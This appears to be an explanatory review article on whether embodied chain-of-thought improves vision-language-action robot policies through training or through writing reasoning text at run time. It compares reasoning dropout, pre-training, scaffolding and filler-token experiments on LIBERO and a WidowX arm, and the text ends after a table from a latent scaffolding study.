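# Does embodied chain-of-thought help robot policies through training or at run time?

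## How a robot policy writes reasoning before it acts, and two ways the text could help

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output movement commands for a robot arm. With embodied chain-of-thought (embodied CoT), before each action the policy writes a short text about its plan, the positions of the objects and the direction the arm should move. It then computes the action with that text as part of its input.

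Policies trained to write reasoning before they act often have higher success rates than policies trained on actions alone, but researchers disagree about why. Learning to produce the text may make lasting changes to the network that improve its actions even when it writes nothing. Or the text may help at run time, by steering the action that follows. The answer determines whether a robot needs to spend time writing at all, and affects whether a person watching it can treat the text as a cause of what the arm does.

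### How a vision-language-action model learns to act

Training starts from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to connect pictures and words from internet data. Engineers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing tasks, usually under a person's remote control. Each moment of a recording supplies an observation o (the camera images and sometimes the joint positions), an instruction l and the action a that the robot took. The method is imitation: adjust the network's weights θ until the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible. In the notation of *π0.5* (2025), which describes a VLA for household chores, the objective is

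maximise E[ log π_θ(a | o, l) ]

where the average E runs over the demonstrations and a may be a "chunk" of several consecutive actions. Nothing in this formula rewards finishing the task. Success rates come later, from running the policy and counting.

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a movement must either be turned into tokens or bypass the model's output. OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters on which much of this research builds, turns movements into tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Each number is assigned to one of 256 bins, and each bin has its own token, so the model outputs a movement as it would a seven-token phrase. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) used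 this scheme on a real robot. In simulation, they used MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA that compresses ten successive actions into seven tokens.

Other designs attach a separate action head. In π0.5, this is an extra set of weights that refines random noise into continuous commands over ten steps, a technique called flow matching. The policy in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has a similar head, which takes the language model's stored internal states as input. The choice of design affects how to interpret experiments that edit the reasoning text. In a token model, the action follows the reasoning in a single sequence, so the network can attend to every word when it generates the action. A separate head receives only the states that its designers expose to it, so an edit to the text might leave the arm's motion unchanged only because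 the head has no access to the edited part.

### One decision step

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced embodied CoT and put its parts in a fixed order, from general to specific. The table shows a lightly shortened example of the reasoning that the paper's policy wrote, then the form of the action that follows such reasoning.

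| Part | Content at this step |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| Plan | Go to the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put the mushroom in |
| Subtask, with reason | The gripper already holds the mushroom, so move to the cup |
| Movement, with reason | The cup is below the arm, so move down |
| Gripper position (pixels) | [111, 61] |
| Objects, with bounding boxes (pixels) | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; wooden table [13, 21, 241, 248] |
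| Action | Seven tokens: position change (3), rotation (3), gripper (1) |

This text is partly wrong. A human operator objected that the cup was in front of the gripper, not below it. One attraction of the method is that a reader can catch such mistakes. But the reader can't tell from the text alone whether the words "move down" would cause a downward motion or merely accompany one.

Zawalski and colleagues generated the training texts automatically by running pretrained models over existing robot recordings. A vision-language model described each scene, an object detector drew the boxes, and a large language model wrote the plan and the subtasks. Annotating more than 2.5 million time steps took seven days. For the movement phrase, software compared the arm's position with its position four steps later and turned the difference into words such as "move left". The annotation therefore coarsely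 summarizes motion from later in the recording, information that is not available to a policy at run time.

Writing out reasoning slows a robot policy down because it has to generate more tokens. The embodied chain-of-thought policy of Zawalski and colleagues generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA, but it beat OpenVLA by 28 percentage points on tests of generalisation.

### What the policy learns, and what it has at run time

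Let r stand for the reasoning text. An embodied CoT policy models the action and the text together, and the chain rule of probability splits the pair into two factors:

p(a, r | o, l) = p(r | o, l) · p(a | r, o, l)

The policy generates the text from the images and the instruction with probability p(r | o, l), then generates the action from the images, the instruction and the text with probability p(a | r, o, l). *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same weights do both. Taking logarithms turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum, so every training example adjusts those weights to predict both the text and the action.

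The formula allows the action to depend on the text but does not require it, because the network also receives the images and the instruction and may get everything it needs from them. *π0.5* uses a stricter split, in which the action depends on the observation and a written subtask but not on the original instruction, so the instruction can affect the action only through the subtask. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts think-then-act, the order described so far, with decide-then-explain, in which the policy chooses an action before it writes any reasoning, p(a | o, l) · p(r | a, o, l).

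In training, r is the annotated text, and the network learns to predict the demonstrated action from it, a practice called teacher forcing. At run time there is no annotation, so the policy conditions on the r it has just written. If that text gives the wrong location for the cup, the policy computes its action from the wrong location. The movement phrase makes this worse because in training it reflects what the demonstrator did next, so the network can learn to rely on it more than is justified at run time, when the phrase is the policy's own guess.

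Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because a model trains on correct prefixes but then has to continue from its own predictions. *LaST0.5* (2026) measured it in a robot policy whose intermediate steps are latent vectors instead of words. The policy succeeded 97.5% of the time when trained only on ground-truth vectors, and 99.4% when it generated the vectors one by one during training. The effect could well be different for text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a wrongly predicted token is still one the network met in training, whereas a wrongly predicted vector can be unlike any input it has seen. But a wrong sentence about the cup can still send the arm to the wrong place, even if its language is familiar to the network.

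Training on p(a | r, o, l) teaches the network to act given a reasoning text, but doesn't directly train it to act without one. Reasoning dropout leaves the text out of a random share of training examples, so the same weights also learn p(a | o, l).

### Two explanations, and how to tell them apart

According to the training explanation, the gain comes from learning to predict the text. To write the cup's bounding box, the network needs internal features that locate the cup. It can then use those features to choose an action, whether or not it writes out the box. Mazzaglia and colleagues propose this hypothesis and compare the result to a practised expert's intuition. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) concludes that if reasoning helps by shaping internal representations, designers can drop the written reasoning at run time and keep the benefit in the weights.

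According to the run-time explanation, writing the text helps the policy act in ways that the features alone do not. Once the policy has written "move to the cup", every later token can attend to that decision, so the policy chooses a motion with the object already decided. The extra tokens also give the network more computation before it acts. A policy that didn't write the text would lose this help.

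Both explanations can hold for the same policy, so the thing to measure is how much each contributes. Take three success rates, invented for illustration:

| | No text at run time | Text written at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on actions only** | 60% | (empty) |
| **Trained on reasoning and actions** | 70% | 74% |

The training effect is the gain from training on reasoning, measured with no text at run time, which is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points. The run-time effect is the further gain from writing and reading the text with training held fixed, which is 74 − 70 = 4 points. If a study reports only the 60% and 74% rates, readers can see the total gain of 14 points but can't tell how much came from each effect. If the middle rate were 76% instead of 70%, the total gain would still be 14 points, but the training effect would be 16 points and the run-time effect −2, so the robot would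 perform better without writing text at run time.

A policy that has never trained on reasoning writes no useful text. Chen and colleagues observe that prompting alone usually fails to get a VLA to reason, though it works for large language models. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of writing reasoning at run time only in policies that have already trained on it, and how much writing would help without that training is unknown.

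Both cells in the bottom row must also use the same weights. Suppose a team trains one policy that always writes and another that never does, and finds a difference of four points. The policies differ in both their training and their behaviour at run time, so the four points could come from either.

### Drop the text, never write it, or edit it

Researchers can measure the run-time effect of the text by keeping the weights, camera images and instruction the same and making the policy act without writing first. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) does this by ending the prompt with an action tag, so that the next tokens have to be action tokens. Mazzaglia and colleagues use a mode word: "act" makes the policy move directly, "think" makes it write first, and "follow" makes it obey a text from outside. The method works cleanly only if the policy was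 also trained on examples without reasoning. One policy in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping* had seen no such examples, so the researchers had to give it extra training before it could skip the text, which changed its weights slightly. Dropping the text also removes both its content and the extra computation used to generate it, so a drop in success does not show which of the two mattered.

To measure the training effect, researchers can train a policy on the reasoning text, have it write none at run time, and compare it with a policy trained on the same demonstrations without the text. Both policies take in images and an instruction and output an action. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* provides a pure case of this setup. During training, an auxiliary branch pulls the network's action representations toward an encoding of a text about the current phase of the movement. The branch is then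 deleted, so the deployed policy cannot write reasoning. A fair comparison should also match the amount of training, since extra passes over the data can help by themselves.

The substitution test checks whether a policy's actions depend on its reasoning text. The experimenter replaces the text before the policy computes the action and leaves the images and weights unchanged. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this by swapping object names, and its results show that the tested policy's actions do depend on the text. When the instruction was correct, a swap in the reasoning text lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. When the swap was in the instruction instead, inserting correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 points of the lost success.

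However, a policy can depend on its text without benefiting from it. If a policy succeeded 70% of the time without text, 70% with its own text and 30% when a false text replaced it, the substitution test would show a strong influence, while removing the text would show a run-time effect of zero. Both results can hold because the policy follows the text it reads, but its own text normally adds nothing it would not have acted on anyway. Judging whether such a text is a faithful account of the action requires a causal definition of faithfulness, which neither test supplies.

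### Where the experiments take place

Most of the simulated results come from LIBERO, a family of tabletop manipulation benchmarks. Three of its suites, described in *LIBERO* (2023), have ten tasks each, and each suite varies either spatial relations, objects or goals. LIBERO-90 has 90 short tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a mug on a plate. Chen and colleagues trained on 3,917 successful demonstrations of these tasks and tested only on instructions from training. They also made harder versions of the tasks with a wider range of starting positions and unfamiliar objects in the scene.

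Scores on the original LIBERO are now close to the maximum, as *See What Matters* (2026) notes, which leaves little room for one method to beat another. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robustness by changing the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout.

Physical tests commonly use a WidowX arm and training data from *BridgeData V2* (2023), a collection of 50,365 demonstrations of 13 skills in 24 environments. Typical tasks are putting a mushroom in a pot or handling an object absent from the training data. Physical trials are slow, so studies run few of them. Chen and colleagues ran 4,500 simulated episodes per policy on standard LIBERO-90, enough to bring the standard error below one percentage point. They ran 444 real-robot trials across four policies, which gave each success rate a standard error of four to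 five points. A run-time effect of four points, as in the invented table, would show clearly in the simulation but could easily go unnoticed on the real arm.

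## The 2025 experiment that separated the possible explanations

In May 2025 Chen and colleagues tried to find out why embodied CoT helps. They trained several policies with the same demonstrations, annotations and network architecture, changing only how each policy used the reasoning text. Some policies learned to write the reasoning, others only read it, and one was given meaningless filler instead. The team tested nine conditions in simulation, with 13,500 episodes each, and four on a real arm. They presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning that September.

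### Three hypotheses

The representation-learning hypothesis, the simplest form of the training explanation, is that learning to write the text improves the network's internal features. If this is the main reason for the gain, a policy should keep most of that gain when it writes no text at run time.

Under the curriculum hypothesis, the benefit also comes from training, but for a different reason. Mapping a camera image directly to a motor command is hard to learn, and a network that fails to learn it may memorise the demonstrations instead. Text in the input makes part of the problem easier, because an phrase such as "move left" largely determines the action. The network can learn that easy step early and build up to the full mapping from image to action, after which the text can be removed. If this is right, the network needs the text as input while it learns to act, but never has to learn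 to write it.

The third hypothesis is that producing the reasoning helps by giving the policy more computation, and that the words hardly matter. A transformer, the type of network inside these policies, does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a policy that produces 250 tokens before its action does far more computation than one that produces none. Chen and colleagues call this added expressivity. Theorists often give the same explanation for why language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their steps.

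None of the three covers the other half of the run-time explanation, which is that the content of the text steers the robot's actions. The evidence on steering comes from switching the text on and off.

### Five recipes

**Reasoning pre-training** has two stages. The network first learns to produce the reasoning text from the image and the instruction, without actions, and then learns to predict actions without the text. **Co-training** uses the same two kinds of example but mixes them in every batch. In both recipes, the policy never has the reasoning text in its context when it predicts an action, so any benefit must come from the weights that the two tasks share.

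**Reasoning dropout** keeps reasoning text and action in one sequence, as in full embodied CoT, but removes parts of the text at random. For each annotated example, the software picks a random whole number from zero to the total number of parts and deletes that many. With the seven parts used in LIBERO, about one annotated example in eight loses all its reasoning text. At run time, the policy acted without writing any reasoning.

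**Scaffolding** is the same as dropout except that its loss, the error signal that training reduces, counts only errors in predicting the action, not the text. The network therefore learns to use the text when it is there but never learns to write any, which isolates the curriculum hypothesis.

**Thinking tokens** test the hypothesis about computation. Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning with copies of one token, a full stop preceded by a space, which occurs nowhere else in the training data. They varied the number of copies from 50 to 350 during training, to match the length of real reasoning, and supplied 100, 200 or 300 at run time.

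The policies did not all receive the same amount of training. In simulation, most trained for 200,000 steps with 128 examples per step. The pre-trained policy had 100,000 steps on text before its 200,000 steps on actions. The co-trained policy used 256 examples per step so that it saw as much text and as many actions as full embodied CoT. The extra training probably matters little, since some policies did almost as well after only 100,000 steps. Any advantage from it would also go to pre-training and co-training, neither of which performed best.

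### What happened in simulation

Chen and colleagues ran every policy on the 90 standard LIBERO tasks and on two harder versions. In one, the region where each relevant object can start is 1.2 times as wide and as long, and at least one object always starts in the added margin. The other also puts one or two unrelated objects in the scene. The table below gives success rates as percentages, and its last column gives each recipe's gain over the standard VLA as a share of the gain from full embodied CoT.

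| Recipe | Standard tasks | Objects moved | Moved, with distractors | Average | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full embodied CoT | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 100% |
| Reasoning dropout, no text at run time | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 98% |
| Reasoning pre-training | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 59% |
| Scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 32% |
| Co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 21% |
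| Standard VLA | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 | 0% |
| Thinking tokens (mean of three lengths) | 79.4 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 63.7 | −40% |

The averages have standard errors of about 0.4 points. Dropout without any text averages 0.2 points below full embodied CoT, well within the noise. Full embodied CoT scores 1.4 points higher on the standard tasks, a little over two standard errors, and 0.9 points lower with distractors. So the training effect accounts for nearly all of the gain in this benchmark.

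A comparison of four recipes shows that training helps most when the network both learns to write the reasoning text and uses it to predict actions. Scaffolding, where the network reads the text during training but doesn't learn to write it, scores 2.9 points higher than the standard VLA. Co-training, where the network learns to write the text but doesn't use it to predict actions, scores 1.9 points higher. Dropout combines both and scores 9.0 points higher, which puts it 6.1 points ahead of scaffolding and 7.1 ahead of co-training.

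Whether the two ingredients seem to reinforce each other depends on which training method is used to measure the effect of writing without reading. Co-training adds 1.9, and the other ingredient adds 2.9. Their sum of 4.8 is far below the combined gain of 9.0, which suggests reinforcement. But pre-training also teaches writing without reading, and it adds 5.4. Using that figure raises the sum to 8.3 and leaves little reinforcement to explain. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on why the order of training matters so much. Chen and colleagues only conjecture that a co-trained network settles on a poor way of mapping images to actions before its better features are ready.

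Chen and colleagues read these results as mainly supporting representation learning, with weak support for a curriculum. That seems right for LIBERO, though the small gaps may be less reliable than their standard errors suggest. The standard errors cover chance variation between test episodes but not variation between training runs of the same recipe, which other people's attempts suggest can matter more.

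Chen and colleagues got 90.8% on the standard tasks with the full recipe. In *Explicit ECoT*, RHYu2233, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trained the same recipe twice and got 87.0% after 100,000 steps and 85.2% after 140,000, over 900 episodes each. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* reports 78.6% with the same type of one-billion-parameter model and the same seven parts of text. It also reports a much smaller benefit from the text, 2.7 points over its own standard VLA, compared with 8.8 for Chen and colleagues. Step counts and evaluation details vary between these attempts, so comparisons within one team's code are safer than comparisons across teams. Even so, co-training and scaffolding gained only two or three points from one training run, which is weak evidence that either one helps.

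### How much the filler tokens rule out

The thinking tokens made the policy worse by 3.7 points on average. The number of tokens made little difference, with scores of 63.9% for 100 tokens, 63.7% for 200 and 63.4% for 300. If the policy were short of computation, more tokens should have helped, and the shortage should affect a one-billion-parameter network more than the seven-billion-parameter model on the real arm. Chen and colleagues conclude that expressivity does not limit the small model's performance.

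However, the test covers only part of the hypothesis. When a policy writes real text, it feeds each token back in as input, so later steps can build on the intermediate results it has written, as a person doing long addition uses a carried digit they wrote down. Filler tokens are the same whatever the network has computed. They let it do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it store a result as a word and continue from there.

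In complexity theory, a transformer given filler tokens stays within the class TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while one that generates a chain of suitable length can reach NC¹, which theorists believe to be larger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of token are not equivalent, but doubt that the theory carries over directly to robots, because nobody can write training text that spells out the exact computation behind a grasp. The experiment still rules out, at least for this model, the explanation that any extra tokens would suffice.

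### The real arm gives a different answer

Chen and colleagues compared the standard VLA, full embodied CoT, pre-training and dropout on the WidowX arm, using OpenVLA and the Bridge data. They ran 111 trials of each policy and published success percentages for each task. The table below converts these percentages back into numbers of successes, which add up to the published totals.

| Type of task | Trials | Standard VLA | Full embodied CoT | Dropout (no text) | Pre-training |
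|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 | 22 | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| Familiar, harder version | 14 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Target placed high up | 12 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Spatial relations (left, right) | 28 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 27 | 5 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| **All** | **111** | **56** | **86** | **67** | **77** |
| **Success rate** | | **50.5% ± 4.7** | **77.5% ± 4.0** | **60.4% ± 4.6** | **69.4% ± 4.4** |

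Full embodied CoT succeeded in 30 more trials than the standard VLA. Pre-training succeeded in 21 more than the standard VLA, or 70% of that gain, and dropout in 11 more, or 37%. The order was reversed in simulation, where dropout kept 98% of the gain from full embodied CoT and pre-training kept 59%.

With so few trials, some of these gaps could be luck. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For full embodied CoT and the standard VLA, that is √(4.0² + 4.7²) = 6.2 points. The gap between them is 27.0 points, or 4.4 times the standard error. As a rule of thumb, a ratio above two is hard to attribute to chance.

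| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embodied CoT over standard VLA | 27.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Pre-training over standard VLA | 18.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Full embodied CoT over dropout | 17.1 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Dropout over standard VLA | 9.9 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Pre-training over dropout | 9.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Full embodied CoT over pre-training | 8.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Three of the six gaps are clearly larger than the noise. The pre-training results show that training on reasoning helps on the real arm even when the policy writes nothing. Full embodied CoT also beats the same kind of policy with its text switched off. The gain from dropout alone could be anything from slightly below zero to more than 20 points, so the 37% figure is very rough. The reversal between pre-training and dropout may not be real, although Chen and colleagues base part of their practical advice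 on it (dropout for narrow sets of tasks, pre-training for diverse ones).

The trials also do not settle whether full embodied CoT is better than pre-training. Full embodied CoT had nine more successes, but six of those came from one task, reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet. The pre-trained policy failed all nine attempts at that task. In the other 102 trials, the two policies differed by only three successes. The pre-trained policy had only 20,000 steps of text before its 80,000 steps of actions, while full embodied CoT had text in its training examples throughout.

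### Whether the text was switched off in the same network

On Bridge, the conditions with and without text very probably share one set of weights. For their dropout policy on the real arm, Chen and colleagues ran the policy that Zawalski and colleagues had already released, with its text turned off, instead of training a new one. They noticed that many moments in the Bridge recordings lack an annotation, so the released policy must have learned from some examples without text and could act without writing any. They describe the two conditions as reasoning "disabled" and "enabled", but never state outright that the column for full embodied CoT comes from the same released weights. If it does, the 17.1 points are a run-time effect in the strict sense, and the largest part of the total gain of 27.0.

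The simulation experiment is more precise, but its comparison is less direct because full embodied CoT and dropout are separately trained policies there. The difference of 0.2 points therefore mixes a change in training with a change at run time. A better comparison would be the dropout policy with its text switched on and off. Chen and colleagues say it does equally well on LIBERO with the text on, but they give no success rate for that condition.

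The missing annotations that made the Bridge test possible also weaken it. In LIBERO, the software removed text deliberately and at random, often leaving part of it in place. On Bridge, text was absent wherever annotations happened to be missing, and the paper says only that this was a significant portion of the data. A policy with little training in acting without text may do badly without it simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Some of the 17.1 points could reflect that unfamiliarity rather than useful guidance from the text. Deliberate dropout on Bridge might have produced a policy that performs better without text, and so a smaller run-time effect.

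### Where the loss falls

The robot succeeded 19 fewer times with the text switched off: seven fewer with unfamiliar objects, six fewer on familiar tasks, four fewer where the target stood high up, and two fewer on the harder familiar tasks. The success rate fell most for high targets (from 7 of 12 to 3 of 12), followed by unfamiliar objects (from 18 of 27 to 11 of 27). The robot did no worse on tasks about left and right, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the many Bridge instructions that contain those words.

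The reported failures fit this pattern. Without text, the arm tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. In two illustrations, the policy writes a bounding box around an object that was not in its training data and then grasps it, but fails the same task with the text off. In another, the arm hits the platform and the pot without text, but rises high enough to clear them when the text is on.

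These are selected examples, and the network may have located the object in both trials but failed in the silent one for some other reason. In other examples from the same paper, the arm succeeded even though the reasoning contained wrong or invented details, so the arm evidently does not depend on every part of the text. Chen and colleagues ran no substitution test that could show which parts it does depend on.

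### Can the policy simply memorise LIBERO's reasoning?

Chen and colleagues attribute the text being unnecessary in simulation but useful on the arm to the variety of the training data. LIBERO-90 has 90 tasks, while Bridge has thousands, and the plan, subtasks and object names for any one LIBERO task barely change between demonstrations. A network can learn such repetitive text during training, so writing it out again adds nothing. The network can't absorb everything in Bridge, so it still benefits from writing the text out at run time.

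The training schedules make this plausible. RHYu2233's first model went through the LIBERO data 22 times in 100,000 steps, so the 200,000 steps used by Chen and colleagues come to about 44 passes. On Bridge, 80,000 steps of 256 examples each make about 20 million examples. These were drawn from at least 2.5 million recorded moments, which comes to about eight passes.

But the bounding boxes and gripper coordinates in the LIBERO text do vary with where things are, and in the harder versions objects start in places that no demonstration covered. A policy that had only memorised coordinates should have done worse there when it couldn't write them out. Instead, dropout and full embodied CoT both scored 70.8%, and dropout did slightly better with distractors. So if the network has internalised the text, it has learned some general ability to locate objects as well as the stock phrases. This is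 a mild test of that ability, though, because the objects were moved only into a margin 1.2 times the original size.

The Bridge results only partly fit the explanation, which predicts that removing the text causes small losses on familiar tasks and large losses on unfamiliar ones. The losses with unfamiliar objects and high targets fit this prediction, as does the lack of any loss on left and right. But successes on familiar tasks fell from 27 in 30 to 21 in 30, a larger drop than predicted, at 20 percentage points or about two standard errors.

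*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping* also tested OpenVLA policies on a WidowX arm with the text suppressed. Training on all seven parts of the text raised successes from 24 of 39 to 35 of 39 on three familiar tasks. The count fell from 17 to 14 on three tasks with unfamiliar target objects, and rose from 21 to 25 in three scenes with distracting objects. The large training effect on familiar tasks and its absence with new objects fit the memorisation account. In the trials of Chen and colleagues, however, the silent policy was no better than the standard VLA on familiar tasks (21 successes against 22) and much better with unfamiliar objects (11 against 5). The results may differ because the policy in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping* had additional training on acting without text, or because 30 or 40 trials per cell are too few to give reliable counts. Across all tasks, the two studies found similar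 gains over the standard VLA, of 10.3 and 9.9 points.

LIBERO and Bridge also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of text diversity. The LIBERO policy is much smaller than the Bridge policy and outputs ten movements per observation instead of one. LIBERO's bounding boxes come from the simulator and are exact, while Bridge's come from a detector that sometimes makes mistakes. Training on LIBERO used deliberate dropout, while training on Bridge had only the gaps left by the annotators. Chen and colleagues did not vary text diversity within one setting, so their explanation for the different results remains a reasonable guess.

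### What the writing costs

Chen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up, from 1 to 1.2 decisions per second with full embodied CoT to 3 to 4 with the silent policies. Those figures come from different hardware. Full embodied CoT ran on an H100, a data-centre processor, with specially compiled code, while the silent policies ran on a consumer 4090 card without such code. On the 4090, full embodied CoT makes only 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, which is 6 to 13 times slower than the silent policies.

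On a physical robot, such delays can lower the success rate. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping*, writing the full text took more than five seconds per step, and grasped objects often slipped from the gripper while the arm waited. Any run-time effect measured on a real arm is therefore the benefit of the text minus the harm from the delay. The 17-point gain on Bridge might have been larger if the same text had been delivered faster.

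## Policies that train on reasoning and act without writing it

In simulation, Chen and colleagues found that a policy trained on reasoning text kept almost all of the benefit when it acted without writing any. They tested one small model, which outputs actions as tokens, on one benchmark. Other teams have run similar experiments with five larger policies, most of which use a separate action head. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled comparison, varying only the action head's access to the text.

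Researchers have published a test of the same weights with the reasoning text switched on for only two of the five policies. The studies of the other three can show a training effect but not a run-time effect.

| Policy | How reasoning enters training | How the policy acts without text | Same weights tested with text on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Training | Network writes text in half the examples and reads supplied text in a quarter | A mode word asks for an action directly | Yes, on three simulated tasks |
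| π0.5 | Network predicts the next subtask, then the action for it | It receives the whole task in place of a subtask | Yes, on four household tasks |
| Latent semantic scaffolding | An extra loss pulls action features toward an encoding of the text | It has no other way to act | Impossible, because it never learns to write |
| ERVLA | Half the examples contain text | A switch in the prompt turns text off | No published result |
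| TacitVLA | Network writes text that its action head cannot read | The action head runs without waiting for text | No, but a separately trained twin reads the text |

### One network with three modes

The mode word in Hybrid Training, which Mazzaglia and colleagues call the modality variable m, selects one of three distributions over the action a and the reasoning text r:

- act: p(a | o, l, m = act)
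- think: p(r | o, l, m = think) · p(a | o, l, r)
- follow: p(a | o, r, m = follow)

In follow mode, the network doesn't receive the original instruction, so it has to get its goal from the supplied text. Each training example uses one mode chosen at random, with a probability of 25% for act, 50% for think and 25% for follow. The method is therefore a form of reasoning dropout with an explicit mode switch and some added training in following text.

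The main tests used ClevrSkills, a simulation in which an arm with a suction gripper places objects beside or on top of one another and builds towers. The reasoning text contained only the current subtask and a rough direction of movement, and its labels came from the simulator's solver. The team trained three-billion-parameter models on 300 to 3,000 demonstrations. In act mode, Hybrid Training beat a standard VLA at every data size. With 3,000 demonstrations, the gap was 3 to 4 points on easier tasks and about 9 on the hardest, which need more than two actions or contain several distracting objects.

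Mazzaglia and colleagues then ran the same weights in act and think modes on three of the hardest tasks and found similar success rates. They give the rates only in a chart without numbers, so a run-time effect of a few points in either direction could be too small to see. The chart shows no gap close to the 17 points that Chen and colleagues measured on a real arm.

Success went up when the researchers replaced the network's own text with directions from the simulator's solver during movements. The network's actions therefore depend on the text, and better text improves them, even though the network's own text adds little.

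The team also varied the mix of modes. With 300 demonstrations, including examples that required writing made a large difference. With more data, that difference disappeared, and mixes that included follow examples tended to do better. Chen and colleagues had found that training helps most when the network both writes the text and acts on it. The ClevrSkills results suggest that writing matters most when demonstrations are scarce, and that acting on the text matters relatively more as the amount of data grows.

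On LIBERO, Mazzaglia and colleagues added Hybrid Training to a recipe that outputs continuous movements instead of action tokens. Success rose from 91.4% to 96.2% on the suite that varies goals and from 84.8% to 89.4% on the suite of long tasks, and fell by less than a point on the other two. They report an overall rise from 92.1% to 93.7%, although the four suite scores for Hybrid Training average 94.2%. When training started from OpenVLA, which was already trained on a large robot dataset, the policies with and without Hybrid Training both reached about 95.3%. Either the benchmark left no room for improvement, or the network had already learned from robot pre-training what the reasoning text would have taught it.

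A test on a physical arm makes the ceiling the more likely explanation. Both policies again started from OpenVLA and were fine-tuned on only 320 demonstrations. The published percentages correspond to 31 successes in 49 trials for Hybrid Training and 20 for the standard policy, a gap of 22 percentage points with a standard error of about 10. Nine of the 11 extra successes came from two tasks that required putting an object in a brown bag, so the gain may apply to fewer tasks than the total suggests. The researchers did not report results for think mode on the arm, so the effect of reasoning at run time remains untested for this method on a physical robot.

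### Skipping the subtask in a household robot

The test in *π0.5* comes closer to everyday use. In mock homes absent from the training data, mobile robots with two arms put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and made a bed. The researchers ran about ten trials of each task and scored the robots' progress. The reasoning text is much shorter than in embodied CoT. From a command such as "clean the bedroom", the model predicts a phrase such as "pick up pillow", which it updates less often than its movements.

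The full model, which predicted subtasks and acted on them, did best. The same model came second when it skipped subtask prediction and sent the whole command straight to the part that produces actions. A model that had never trained on subtask data did significantly worse. The version that skipped prediction also did better than one that got its subtasks from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model with no training on robot data.

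The training effect therefore also appears on physical robots doing multi-step tasks, with some additional run-time effect. The researchers conclude that a significant portion of the benefit comes from subtask prediction in the training data. They publish the scores only as a chart, so readers cannot work out how large that portion is.

Two details of the design complicate the split between training and run-time benefits. π0.5 learns its actions from short subtasks, so a whole household task is an unusual input, and some of the full model's advantage may come from avoiding it. Lu and colleagues also raise this problem, noting that the experiment turns off text in a model trained to depend on it. The subtask data also taught the model to draw boxes around relevant objects before naming the subtask, so the training effect comes from the box and subtask labels together.

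### Can reasoning help a network that never writes it?

Hybrid Training and π0.5 train the network to produce the reasoning text. Latent semantic scaffolding, the method in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, uses the text only as a target for the network's internal features. It differs from the similarly named scaffolding recipe of Chen and colleagues, in which the network takes the text as input.

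The researchers started with a two-billion-parameter policy that had already learned from recordings of human hands. They collected 500 more human demonstrations of adjusting a bottle, and a language model divided each into phases (approach, grip, rotate, withdraw) and wrote one sentence about the physical cause and effect in each phase. A fixed text encoder turned every sentence into a vector e. The policy represents its next movement as 16 internal vectors z₁ to z₁₆, and a small extra network g maps these into the same space as the sentences. Training then minimises

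L = L_action + 0.1 · average over i of [1 − cos(g(z_i), e_p(i))]

where L_action is the usual error in the predicted movement and p(i) is the phase that vector i belongs to. The cosine equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the second term shrinks as the features of a movement line up with the sentence about its phase. The researchers then delete g and the text encoder and fine-tune the policy on 50 robot demonstrations.

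The table gives success rates in 100 simulated trials of the bottle task. Every row after the first uses the 500 extra demonstrations.

| Use of the reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|
| No extra demonstrations | 70% |
| Extra demonstrations, no reasoning | 79% |
| Text as an input | 71% |
| Text as tokens to predict | 74% |
| Features aligned to one encoding per episode | 85% |
| Features aligned to one encoding per phase | 90% |
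| Features aligned to the bare instruction | 58% |

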